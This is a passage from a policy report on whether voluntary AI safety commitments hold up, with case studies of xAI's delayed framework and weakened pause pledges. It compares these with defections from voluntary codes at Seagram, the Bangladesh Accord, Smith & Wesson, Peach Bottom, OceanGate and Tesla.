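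Safety frameworks have a similar problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. Vague wording lowers p in the inequality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also reports that outsiders have so far done little to assess whether companies comply with their frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists.

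The rankings that attract the most press come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence from before 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

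| Company | 2023 commitments met, per Wang and colleagues | Safety index score, summer 2026 (maximum 4.3) | Place among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2.66 | 1st |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2.28 | 2nd |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | 2.01 | 3rd |
| Meta | 66.7% | 1.32 | 4th |
| xAI | did not sign | 0.65 | 7th |

Since the winter 2025 edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Their grades changed less than their ranks, from a D for both companies in the winter to a D+ for Meta and an F for xAI in the summer. Meta gained credit for a more detailed safety framework and for paying people who report flaws relevant to catastrophic risks, but the panel criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages former staff from speaking up.

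xAI's assessment was harsh. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had also failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, which left the panel with less to go on. Silence of this kind is ambiguous, because a company with good unpublished practices and one with none would look much the same. But xAI could have corrected any mistake by filling in a form, and apparently did not think a better grade was worth the trouble.

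The grades warrant some caution. The institute could not verify what companies told it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share that concern. Mistral, a French developer that came last, complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download a model and add their own safeguards. These concerns do not easily explain why Meta rose and xAI fell, since most of the graders and indicators stayed the same.

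Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and cited the five that replied as proof that they care, though he has an interest in believing this. Meta's improvement might be an example of the survey's influence, but the institute itself notes that several companies, including Meta and xAI, filled out their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe. They could have done so out of fear of regulators, even without the ranking.

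### How xAI came to publish a framework

xAI offers a closer look at the effect of criticism, because it missed its own deadline for the framework it had promised at Seoul, and outsiders made a fuss. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the Seoul signers had failed to carry out some part of their promises, and named xAI, Meta and Mistral among them.

That month xAI (2025) published a draft listing the tests it intended to use. For one test of virology skills, however, the draft gave the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example, and xAI left the real figure to a later version. xAI was supposed to finish by 10 May. Çelebi (2025), citing The Midas Project's findings, reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company missed that date.

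In July xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer normally describes a model's abilities, limits and dangers. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Researchers at OpenAI also criticized the release. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* (Al-Sibai), one critic had hesitated to comment on a competitor but said "it's not about competition".

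xAI published its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August, more than three months late. It released its first model card at about the same time.

The framework appeared about five weeks after the row over Grok 4, which is one reason to think that criticism worked. xAI has also kept publishing. In April 2026, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) described tests for malicious use and loss of control, and for help with weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. No such report was public a year earlier. The thresholds are now numerical too. Under the December update, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions before release.

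But the case that little changed is stronger on conduct. The August framework's only numerical threshold for loss of control was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. ailabwatch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues its own goals with disastrous results. xAI kept the same threshold in December. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no procedure connected a failed threshold to the decision to release a model, so even a good threshold might not prevent a release.

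Regulation could also explain the later documents. The December version includes a statement of compliance with California's law on frontier AI, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the June revision, uses terms from the EU Code of Practice. At most, reputation explains part of the August framework, because xAI had already promised to produce one.

The most likely explanation is that criticism sped up the August framework but had little effect on how xAI decides what to release. That fits the inequality because C differs so much between practices. Writing a framework takes some staff time, while holding back a finished model for a month means losing sales and perhaps customers. The same bad press can outweigh the staff time and still fall far short of the lost business.

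To judge whether reputation still influences a company, an outsider should weigh what the company gains and loses from each practice separately. They should also look for times when criticism led it to make a substantial sacrifice, such as delaying a release over a failed test or giving a safety team the power to stop one. If years of criticism have produced only documents, further criticism will probably have the same result.

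### How one refusal loosens other companies' promises

A holdout also changes the incentives for companies that signed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has promised to pause if its model becomes too dangerous. Pausing would cost it $50 million if its rivals paused too, and breaking the promise would cost $100 million in lost trust, so it keeps the promise. Now suppose that a holdout keeps selling a similar model and takes the pausing company's customers, raising the cost of pausing to $200 million. The signer will be tempted to break the promise, or to rewrite it before it applies. It can also argue, with some justification, that its pause would protect nobody from the holdout's model.

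Promises to pause have become weaker. At Seoul, the signers agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute, by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

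Anthropic's change is the most informative because the company ranks first in the index and so has the most to lose from looking unreliable. In 2026 it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute called version 3.0 a "walk-back on pause commitments" and urged Anthropic to reverse it, but Anthropic still came first in the next ranking. If a company can loosen a central promise and still rank first, its reputation relative to its peers restrains it only weakly when they are loosening their promises too.

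It would be wrong to blame xAI or any other single holdout for this, because a clause about competitors can refer to Chinese developers as well as American ones, and to other signers as well as companies that refused. Getting one domestic holdout to adopt the norms might therefore not be enough to restore the old promises, but it would remove one excuse for abandoning them.

Reasonable people disagree about whether a promise to stop only if rivals do is worse than an unconditional one. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take its place, and it will have less influence over how the technology develops. But a company that always waits for its rivals can never set an example for them, and if every company waits, none of them stops. The disagreement depends largely on whether one company's pause would make other companies more likely to pause or make governments act.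 No one can find out until a frontier developer stops at a significant loss to itself.

Looser promises also make it harder to criticise a holdout. Marks's complaint about Grok 4 relied on other major developers having published safety reports. A critic who wants xAI to promise to pause can no longer point to four competitors with firm pledges of that kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they endorse the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said much the same. But the Future of Life Institute points out that their proposals would take effect only if several well-funded developers, including some in China, stopped at once on terms that each could verify. The proposals also don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. To make its conditional promise credible, a company could answer those questions in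 advance and say which competitors count and what it will do instead of pausing. Without such details, it can excuse almost any release by pointing to a rival close behind, since frontier developers nearly always have one.

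## How one defector changes a voluntary code

Frontier AI developers are still loosening their promises, so nobody knows how far they will go. Comparable cases in other industries have ended, each with a different result for the norm. Seagram broke a voluntary ban on advertising spirits, Walmart and Gap refused to join a factory safety agreement, and Smith & Wesson accepted gun safety rules that every other gun maker rejected.

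### Seagram and spirits on television

American distillers stopped advertising on the radio in 1936 and kept off television from 1948. No law required this; their trade association adopted the ban to placate people angry about the end of Prohibition. Brewers and winemakers, who faced less hostility, never adopted one, and over time this put distillers at a disadvantage. Between 1970 and 1995, spirits fell from 44% to 29% of the American alcohol market while beer rose from 45% to 59%, according to Regulation's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* (1998), which favours self-regulation.

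In the autumn of 1995, Seagram executives wrote a 27-page memorandum on how to abandon the ban. They decided to start advertising quietly on cable and local stations instead of announcing the change. By June 1996 a Crown Royal whisky advert had run on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram said the ban penalised spirits because beer and wine faced no restrictions (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996).

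The ban lasted five more months. Two other distillers moved to follow Seagram, and on 7 November 1996 the association's policy board voted unanimously to end the ban. The board's eight members represented about 90% of the spirits sold in the United States. The unanimous vote suggests that most distillers already wanted to advertise and that none had wanted to be criticized for going first.

President Clinton called the decision "simply irresponsible" in the White House's *Radio Address of the President to the Nation* (1996), and the Republican leader of the Senate also condemned it. The distillers did not restore the ban, but broadcasters largely kept it in effect. ABC, CBS, Fox and big cable channels such as ESPN and MTV refused spirits adverts, and NBC advised its stations to do the same.

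*Regulation* attributes this to money. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, and broadcasters feared that a public outcry over spirits would lead to restrictions on beer adverts too. The chairman of Black Entertainment Television, which accepted spirits adverts, suspected that other broadcasters wanted to please the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which was then deciding whether to charge them for new digital channels. The FCC's chairman had urged broadcasters to refuse the adverts. In April 1997 the FCC let them have the channels free, which may have cost the Treasury as much as $10 billion. This explanation is conjecture, but broadcasters certainly had reason to keep the FCC happy.

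The attempt at formal regulation failed in July 1997, when the FCC's commissioners split two to two on whether even to open an inquiry. Officials also struggled to answer the distillers' complaint about fairness. When reporters asked Clinton why a beer advert was any better, he answered that there should be "no backsliding", according to the White House's *Remarks by the President on Distilled Liquor Advertising* (1997). This is a decent argument for keeping an imperfect rule, but it does nothing for the companies the rule disadvantages.

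The networks' refusal to air spirits adverts held for about fifteen years. NBC broke with the others in December 2001 but reversed itself three months later, after the House and Senate commerce committees told it to reconsider or face hearings (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, 2002). By the spring of 2012, CBS, ABC and NBC were all taking spirits adverts late at night (Schultz, *Hard Time*, 2012).

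Meanwhile, the distillers had found other outlets. By April 1998 Seagram had advertised in 51 television markets, often through independent stations in smaller cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising* (1998). Cable then grew, and *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Advertising on Television* (Jernigan, Ross and colleagues, 2013) reports that young people's exposure to alcohol adverts on television rose by 71% between 2001 and 2009, largely because of spirits adverts on cable. The big networks still refused spirits adverts for most or all of that period, but their refusal did not protect many of the children whom the ban's defenders had in mind.

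A weaker rule survived, under which companies avoid programmes with too many viewers under 21. At first adults had to make up only half of the audience. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) criticised that standard in 1999, and the industry then raised it to 70%, according to FTC (2003). Jernigan and colleagues checked 196,494 adverts shown in 25 local markets in 2010 and found that 23.7% broke the limit. The study sampled the programmes with the most young viewers, so the rate across all television was probably lower. The audience rule's one advantage over the old ban is that it covers beer and wine.

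### Walmart, Gap and the Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,129 people. Within three weeks, clothing companies and trade unions founded the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. The companies promised to have their suppliers' factories inspected and to make sure money was available for repairs.

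The Accord was new, so Walmart and Gap were holdouts, not defectors. But unions had already put many of its terms to them and other buyers after publishing a list of proposals in 2010, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, an advocacy group for garment workers. In 2013 the two retailers objected that the Accord was legally binding and that its financial commitment was open-ended. *Rival Safety Agreements for Bangladesh Garment Factories Announced* (Smallteacher, 2013) reports that they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety that July, in the same week that the Accord began work.

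| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members in 2013 | 72 companies from more than fifteen countries | 17 brands from two countries |
| Origin | Companies negotiated it with unions | Retailers designed it without consulting workers' representatives |
| Money for repairs | Members must ensure that every covered factory has enough | Members may offer loans on terms they set themselves |
| Penalty for a member that breaks its promise | Arbitration, which courts in its home country can enforce | Expulsion |

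The entries for the Alliance come from its critics: Clean Clothes Campaign's *Comparison*, Worker Rights Consortium's *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart Gap Plan a Sham* and Capital & Main's *Walmart’s Worthless “Alliance” for Bangladesh Factories*. The Alliance described its programme as legally binding, but Worker Rights Consortium's *FAQ on the Alliance* says the programme was voluntary in every way that mattered.

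Walmart and Gap were reasonable to worry about cost, since a company that promises to pay for whatever repairs turn out to be necessary can't know what it will owe. But PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch, which are also American, accepted that risk.

By March 2017 the two programmes covered 2,256 factories with 3.2 million workers, about 63% of the workers in Bangladesh's export garment factories, according to NYU Stern (2017). A year later, researchers at the same business school estimated that 80% to 90% of the factories had dealt with their deficiencies. The Alliance's director said about half of its 666 factories had made their repairs. The Accord's factories did considerably better if both figures use the same definition of a finished repair, but they may not.

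*Binding Power* (Anner 2018) credits the Accord's success to its legal force, the power it gave workers' representatives, and its members' duty to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. By 2018, 109 factories that would not cooperate had lost their contracts, and no Accord member could buy from them. Labour groups that had signed the Accord as witnesses reported, through the Maquila Solidarity Network, that in four years no fire, electrical fault or structural failure had killed anyone in a factory with an active or completed repair plan. Although these groups had an interest in the Accord's success, deaths are harder to explain away than missed inspections.

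The Alliance also helped make hundreds of factories safer. NYU Stern's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* found that both programmes inspected factories and oversaw repairs, and that foreign initiatives had improved conditions in many of them. Some of the Alliance's early claims should be discounted, however, because Walmart had carried out more than 200 of the first 400 inspections it counted on its own before the Alliance started work, according to the Worker Rights Consortium.

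Whether workers would have been better off without the Alliance depends on what Walmart and Gap would have done instead. If public anger would eventually have pushed them into the Accord, the Alliance let them make a weaker promise. If they would have joined no agreement at all, it brought inspections to factories that might have had none. Both companies were unenthusiastic about similar terms in 2010, which makes the second possibility more likely, although the scale of the Rana Plaza disaster might have changed their minds.

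The rival code did not weaken the Accord. More than 175 companies signed the successor agreement in its first year, and in November 2023 brands and unions negotiated a new binding agreement for Bangladesh, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. This is probably partly because the original Accord was a contract. A member that preferred Walmart's lighter obligations still had to meet its own or face arbitration, whereas a distiller that wanted to follow Seagram could simply buy airtime.

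### Smith & Wesson and the gun safety agreement

Smith & Wesson shows what can happen to a company that accepts safety rules when its peers refuse them. By early 2000 it faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities that wanted gun makers to cover the costs of gun violence. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had threatened another suit on behalf of the country's public housing authorities. The company's chief executive, Ed Shultz, negotiated in secret with federal officials, mostly at airports, according to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by the advocacy group Smoking Gun. Glock joined the talks in February and left in early March.

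On 17 March 2000 Smith & Wesson became the only gunmaker to sign the code. It agreed to fit locks on its guns, to develop "smart guns" that only an authorised user could fire, and to sell only through dealers who ran background checks on every buyer. In return, cities would drop their lawsuits and public bodies would favour its guns. HUD (2000) announced the next day that it would direct 3,200 housing authorities to prefer companies that adopted the code, and it urged mayors to do the same for their police.

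The National Rifle Association called the deal a "futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), and angry gun owners boycotted the company. Its sales fell by nearly 40% in a year. In April 2000, Smith & Wesson published its own reading of the agreement, which held that the terms mostly described what it already did and bound dealers only when they sold its guns. This did not end the boycott, and it gave gun control campaigners a reason to attack the deal as well. Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) called the settlement a sham.

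Shultz had left by September. In May 2001 the company's British owner, Tomkins, sold it for $15 million, having paid $112.5 million in 1987, according to Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The boycott does not account for the whole loss, because the buyer took on the lawsuits, which lowered the price, and handgun sales were falling nationwide, as ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported that month. Smith & Wesson's 2002 annual report, *Form 10-KSB*, shows that the buyer also guaranteed a $30 million debt that the company owed Tomkins, so Tomkins stood to recover more than the $15 million sale price.

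The promised preference in public purchasing did little to help. By June 2000, 411 localities had pledged to favour Smith & Wesson, but only when choosing among similar guns at the same price, according to News On 6's *House Chided Over Gun Vote* (2000). That month the House of Representatives voted 218 to 207 to stop HUD from running or expanding the group of localities. Attempts to block the agreement itself failed narrowly in June and July. After George W. Bush became president, about 90 House members asked his housing secretary to abandon the group, as Hausman reported in the gun trade press. The administration dropped the whole agreement.

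Even a firm preference from police buyers might not have made up for the lost sales. HUD had said that law enforcement bought more than a quarter of all firearms, but according to Smith & Wesson's annual report for 2002, police accounted for about 15% of its handgun sales, American consumers for roughly 65%, and buyers abroad for the rest. If the police share was similar before the boycott, police forces would have had to buy nearly four times as many of its guns to offset a 40% fall in total sales.

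The company did not get the legal protection either. Nine of the cities and counties that signed the agreement were suing the company, and two years later none had dropped it from their lawsuits on the agreed terms.

No other gun maker signed. NRA-ILA's *Lawsuit Filed Against Gun Control Conspiracy* (2000) announced that seven of them and their trade body had sued Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary behind the deal, along with two state attorneys general and officials of 14 municipalities. The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had conspired to restrain trade. Cuomo later recalled that the companies expected a Bush victory to bring them legal immunity and saw no reason to settle before the election. Bush won, and Congress gave the industry broad protection from lawsuits in 2005.

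### What decides the outcome

Seagram's defection ended the spirits advertising ban because its peers disliked the ban too. A defector's effect on a code therefore depends on whether competitors condemn it or copy it. Among AI developers, the likely reaction differs by norm. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, which suggests that the norm of publishing one had real support. By contrast, four leading developers have weakened or dropped their own pledges to pause. If a holdout openly rejected pausing, they might follow it, as the other distillers followed Seagram.

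A code that its members have abandoned can survive for a while if a few gatekeepers control most access to customers and have their own reasons to enforce it. The networks had beer revenue to protect and a regulator to please. Those reasons had nothing to do with the merits of the ban, but they made the networks more dependable than an appeal to conscience would have. They also made the arrangement fragile, because it could last only as long as officials kept up the pressure, and it didn't cover outlets that the networks didn't own. An outsider who hopes that a cloud company will restrain an AI developer should likewise ask what the company loses by serving the developer and where else the developer can go.

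Holdouts tend to write a weaker code when the public demands action and they are big enough to organise an alternative, as Walmart and Gap did after Rana Plaza. The September accord on AI is similar in some ways. The head of Meta, a holdout on government testing in June, drafted it, and it has no penalty for a breach. But Anthropic and OpenAI also signed it, without giving up the stricter promises they had accepted elsewhere. Officials may start to treat the easier text as sufficient. Comparing it with the stricter promises on who pays, who checks and what happens after a breach, as in the Bangladesh table, makes that harder.

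Smith & Wesson's experience is discouraging for a government trying to win over one company from a group of holdouts. The company's customers could punish it within days, but its rewards depended on hundreds of local governments, a divided Congress and the next election. A better offer would deliver its main benefit at signing, such as a guaranteed-volume contract or a court order ending a lawsuit. That benefit would also have to be large compared with the sales at risk.

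### Where the comparison with AI fails

Breaking the advertising ban did not risk a catastrophe, and it was debatable whether it did any harm, since the FTC had reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that alcohol advertising significantly affects how much people drink. When harm is gradual and uncertain, a ban that keeps most adverts off the air for fifteen years is a partial success. Similar gaps in restrictions on an AI model that helps people make biological weapons could be disastrous, because one customer intent on making a weapon may be enough. Gatekeepers can still reduce a developer's revenue and so persuade it to add safeguards, but they can't make a dangerous model safe by keeping it off most platforms.

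The distillers' complaint about beer has a closer parallel in AI, where American developers say that safety norms handicap them against Chinese competitors who have promised less. The US government could have offered the distillers the common rule for all alcohol that they requested in 1997. It has no power to impose a common rule on Chinese AI companies, so the developers' complaint is harder to settle.

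Building inspectors had an easier job than AI testers do. Engineers know how much weight a column can bear and what a sprinkler system should do, and anyone can check later whether a factory installed one. Standards for whether a model is safe are less settled, so a binding AI agreement would leave more for arbitrators to decide. The Accord's members also signed after the Rana Plaza collapse had killed more than a thousand people, whereas the AI norms are supposed to prevent the first disaster. Companies may refuse binding terms until one happens. Even so, it helps to prepare a text in advance, as the unions did with their 2010 proposals, so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing in the weeks after a disaster.

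The risk to an AI holdout that changes its mind may also be smaller than Smith & Wesson's fate suggests. Smith & Wesson abandoned a united industry, while a developer that accepts outside testing today would be joining most of its peers, who would have no reason to sue its partners or wait for it to fail. Its customers could still object. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could probably present the tests as a mark of quality, but one that attracted its users by having few restrictions would face a greater risk of backlash from them.

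## What stopped safety holdouts in other technologies

Smith & Wesson's customers punished it for accepting safety rules. More often, a company resists a safety practice over the objections of people who understand its technology, as happened at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a submersible operator, Tesla, and the face-search company Clearview AI. Objections alone did little in any of the four cases, and only a regulator, a court or an accident changed what the company did.

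### Peach Bottom

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's nuclear plants. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter from the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how it worked by about 2010. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each plant every two years. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a closed room and told them every plant's grade. Any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Poor grades also raised a plant's insurance premiums.

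The utilities put up with this because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which takes its title from a phrase for this shared risk, presents the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success. The Peach Bottom episode helped build that reputation.

Philadelphia Electric, which operated Peach Bottom, belonged to INPO and let its inspectors in, but it did not practise the norm it had signed up to. Former xAI employees allege the same of xAI. The record on Philadelphia Electric is unusually full because the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, that listed the warnings one by one. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) gives the regulator's account.

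| Date | INPO | NRC | Philadelphia Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 to June 1985 | Finds declining performance and tells the two top executives | Inspector sees an operator apparently asleep | Draws up an improvement programme |
| January 1986 | Gives the plant a 5 and writes again because managers are defensive | | Keeps the plant running |
| June to November 1986 | Raises the grade to 4 | Proposes a fourth fine; its chairman meets the chief executive privately | Draws up a second programme and hires outside engineers to work alongside the operators |
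| March 1987 | | Receives a tip on the 24th and orders a shutdown on the 31st | Closes the plant |
| August to October 1987 | Tells directors that nothing fundamental has changed; gives the plant another 5 | Sets the company's recovery plan aside | Blames mainly the plant's staff |
| January to April 1988 | Writes to the board | Receives a new plan | Replaces its top two executives |

After more than two years of criticism from INPO, the company had started new programmes but kept the same managers. *Changing Business as Usual* describes an INPO rating of 5 as triggering a shutdown, but Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first 5. The NRC tried milder measures than a shutdown. It fined the company repeatedly, and the NRC's chairman raised the problem with the company's chief executive in person, but neither step had a lasting effect. In the end, the regulator differed from the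 industry peers at INPO in its power to stop the plant from producing electricity.

The NRC needed evidence to use that power, and the evidence came from people inside the plant. In late 1986 the company had placed six General Electric engineers on the operators' shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told Philadelphia Electric's managers what they saw, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. Operators had been sleeping on duty and playing video games, and one witness described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's visiting teams had noticed poor supervision and low standards for years but could not see everything that people working nights at the plant could. Pate wrote that the operators' behaviour was worse than the company had led INPO to believe.

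Some accounts give INPO more credit for the Peach Bottom shutdown. *Changing Business as Usual* attributes the NRC's order to INPO's concerns. King and Lenox similarly describe a plant, possibly Peach Bottom, that closed after INPO shared its assessment with the regulator. The NRC's own report instead cites a tip it received in March 1987 and Peach Bottom's enforcement history. INPO's warnings may have made officials more willing to believe the tip, but the documents don't show that the warnings caused the shutdown.

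INPO had a larger effect afterwards. For nine months Philadelphia Electric blamed the scandal on one plant's staff. It removed the shift superintendents and the plant manager, but nobody at headquarters lost a job. The chief operating officer told Pate that a consulting firm had found no deeper fault in the company, but the firm's president phoned Pate the next day and told him that it had.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the head of a committee of the company's directors. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed it on low standards at headquarters. He doubted that the same managers would behave differently after a reorganisation. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC, which would make it hard for the directors to ignore. Pate asked for this disclosure openly, although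 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes INPO as leaking damaging information to the regulator.

Austin sent it to the NRC on 29 January and said the company saw "no new substantive issues" in it. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. On 7 March the company named a new president and announced that its chief executive would retire after the annual meeting in April (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). Other utilities also helped, and a neighbouring one lent its nuclear chief to run the company's reactors (NRC, *Philadelphia Electric Co. Realignment of Nuclear Management*, 1988). He then stayed permanently. By late April the new chief executive was telling officials that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC, *Meeting Summary*, 1988).

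The timing suggests that the letter mattered, since the executives kept their jobs through nine months of shutdown before Pate wrote and for only about three months afterwards. But the directors also faced losses every week that the plant stood idle, and the NRC had set aside a recovery plan that put too little blame on headquarters. In a later assessment, the NRC credited "considerable prodding" by itself and other outside organisations for the company's change of approach. Most likely, the regulator gave the directors a reason to act, and INPO told them whom to replace, with the authority of people who ran such plants themselves. Pate's letter would probably have had no more effect than his letters of 1986 if the plant had still been running. The NRC might still have forced out the executives without the letter, but more slowly.

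The plant's two reactors stayed shut for two years, until the NRC let them restart in April 1989. The company spent about $250 million on plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it made up at most half a percent of that cost. Nearly all of the loss in the earlier inequality came from being unable to operate.

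Philadelphia Electric's recovery plans added inspectors, review boards and outside advisers. Pate thought there were too many. He expected the extra layers to weaken the line managers who had to fix the plant, and to show staff that top management did not trust them. The September accord likewise adds an internal team, an auditor and a board committee. These additions will help only if the person who decides to release a model is also accountable for that decision.

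Companies that share a reputation can protect it by making each other safer or by keeping each other quiet, which matters for Trump's idea that the companies will police each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both began to come out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that other plant owners pressed the two to settle. AI developers will have the same choice when one of them learns of another's accident.

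### OceanGate

OceanGate, a company in Washington state, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. Operators of deep-diving passenger submersibles customarily have them classed, which means an independent society of engineers reviews the design, watches the construction and testing, and inspects the craft regularly afterwards. OceanGate refused to have Titan classed. Titan's hull was made largely of carbon fibre, a material with little record in deep-diving passenger craft.

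OceanGate received two clear warnings in early 2018. In January David Lochridge, its director of marine operations, delivered a report on Titan's defects, and the company fired him. In March more than three dozen specialists signed a letter warning Stockton Rush, the chief executive, that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. They asked him to test Titan under a classification society's supervision and objected to marketing that implied it met a society's standards. According to Will Kohnen, who organised the letter, Rush rejected the criticism but the company made its marketing clearer. This made the marketing more honest but did not change the hull.

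In a 2019 blog post, OceanGate explained why it had not had Titan classed. It said that classification could take years for a new design, and that most accidents at sea came from operator mistakes, which inspecting a hull would not prevent. The complaint about delay had some force, because classification societies had no well-tried rules for a hull like Titan's. The argument about operators was much weaker. If structural failures were rare among submersibles, that was partly because the societies had checked the structures, so OceanGate could not expect the same record from an unchecked hull.

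Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing Rush and four others. In their August 2025 report, Coast Guard investigators called the deaths "preventable" and made 17 recommendations (U.S. Coast Guard, *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*, 2025). Sea Technology's *USCG Report* lists the main causes as inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection. According to Deliso's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (2025), Rush ignored repeated warnings of the danger.

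Several outside parties could have stopped the dives, or at least made them harder to sell:

- A classification society could refuse to approve Titan, but OceanGate didn't need its approval to put the craft in the water.
- The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, received Lochridge's complaint that the company had punished him for raising safety concerns. OceanGate sued him while the agency was still working through the case, and he withdrew the complaint late in 2018. The investigators counted this weak protection for whistleblowers among the causes of the disaster.
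- The Coast Guard heard of Lochridge's safety allegations from OSHA and failed to pursue them. OceanGate had also made it hard to tell which rules applied. It called its passengers "mission specialists", presented the dives partly as research, and launched from a Canadian ship in international waters.
- Customers could stay away. They signed waivers that mentioned the risk of death, and some people did turn the trip down, but the company needed only a few at a time and found others willing to pay up to $250,000.

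After a dive in July 2022, people aboard OceanGate's submersible Titan heard a loud bang, and the strain sensors then showed a change in how the hull behaved. The investigators concluded that the company should have analysed the data and acted on it. An outside inspector with a right to see the readings could have kept Titan ashore the following summer, but no inspector had that right, and the company alone decided whether to dive. WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO* reports that OceanGate wound down its operations after the disaster.

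The chair of the OceanGate investigation called for stronger oversight and for "clear options" for operators whose ideas fall outside existing rules (Salina Post, 2025). The call for clear options is also relevant to anyone dealing with an AI developer, because a company in a hurry has a ready excuse to skip review if the only alternative takes years. A shorter provisional test, with dives limited to a safe depth until the hull had a track record, would have removed most of OceanGate's excuse.

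### Tesla

In May 2016 a Tesla driving on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing a road in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes and makes recommendations, which companies can ignore. Another federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can force a recall.

The NTSB examined where drivers could use the system and how well the car detected whether they were paying attention. In September 2017 it asked six carmakers to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Tesla detected attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which an NTSB expert called "a poor surrogate measure". Tesla was the only one of the six that had not replied by February 2020. The board's chairman disclosed this at a hearing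 on another fatal crash, according to KQED's *Apple Engineer Killed in Tesla Crash Was Playing Smartphone Game, NTSB Says*.

His successor, Jennifer Homendy, repeated the requests in an October 2021 letter to Elon Musk, four years after the board first made them (PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021)). The other five companies had described the steps they were taking, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*. Tesla still had not "officially" responded, in Homendy's word. Writing a reply takes little effort, so Tesla's silence suggests that it didn't value the board's good opinion.

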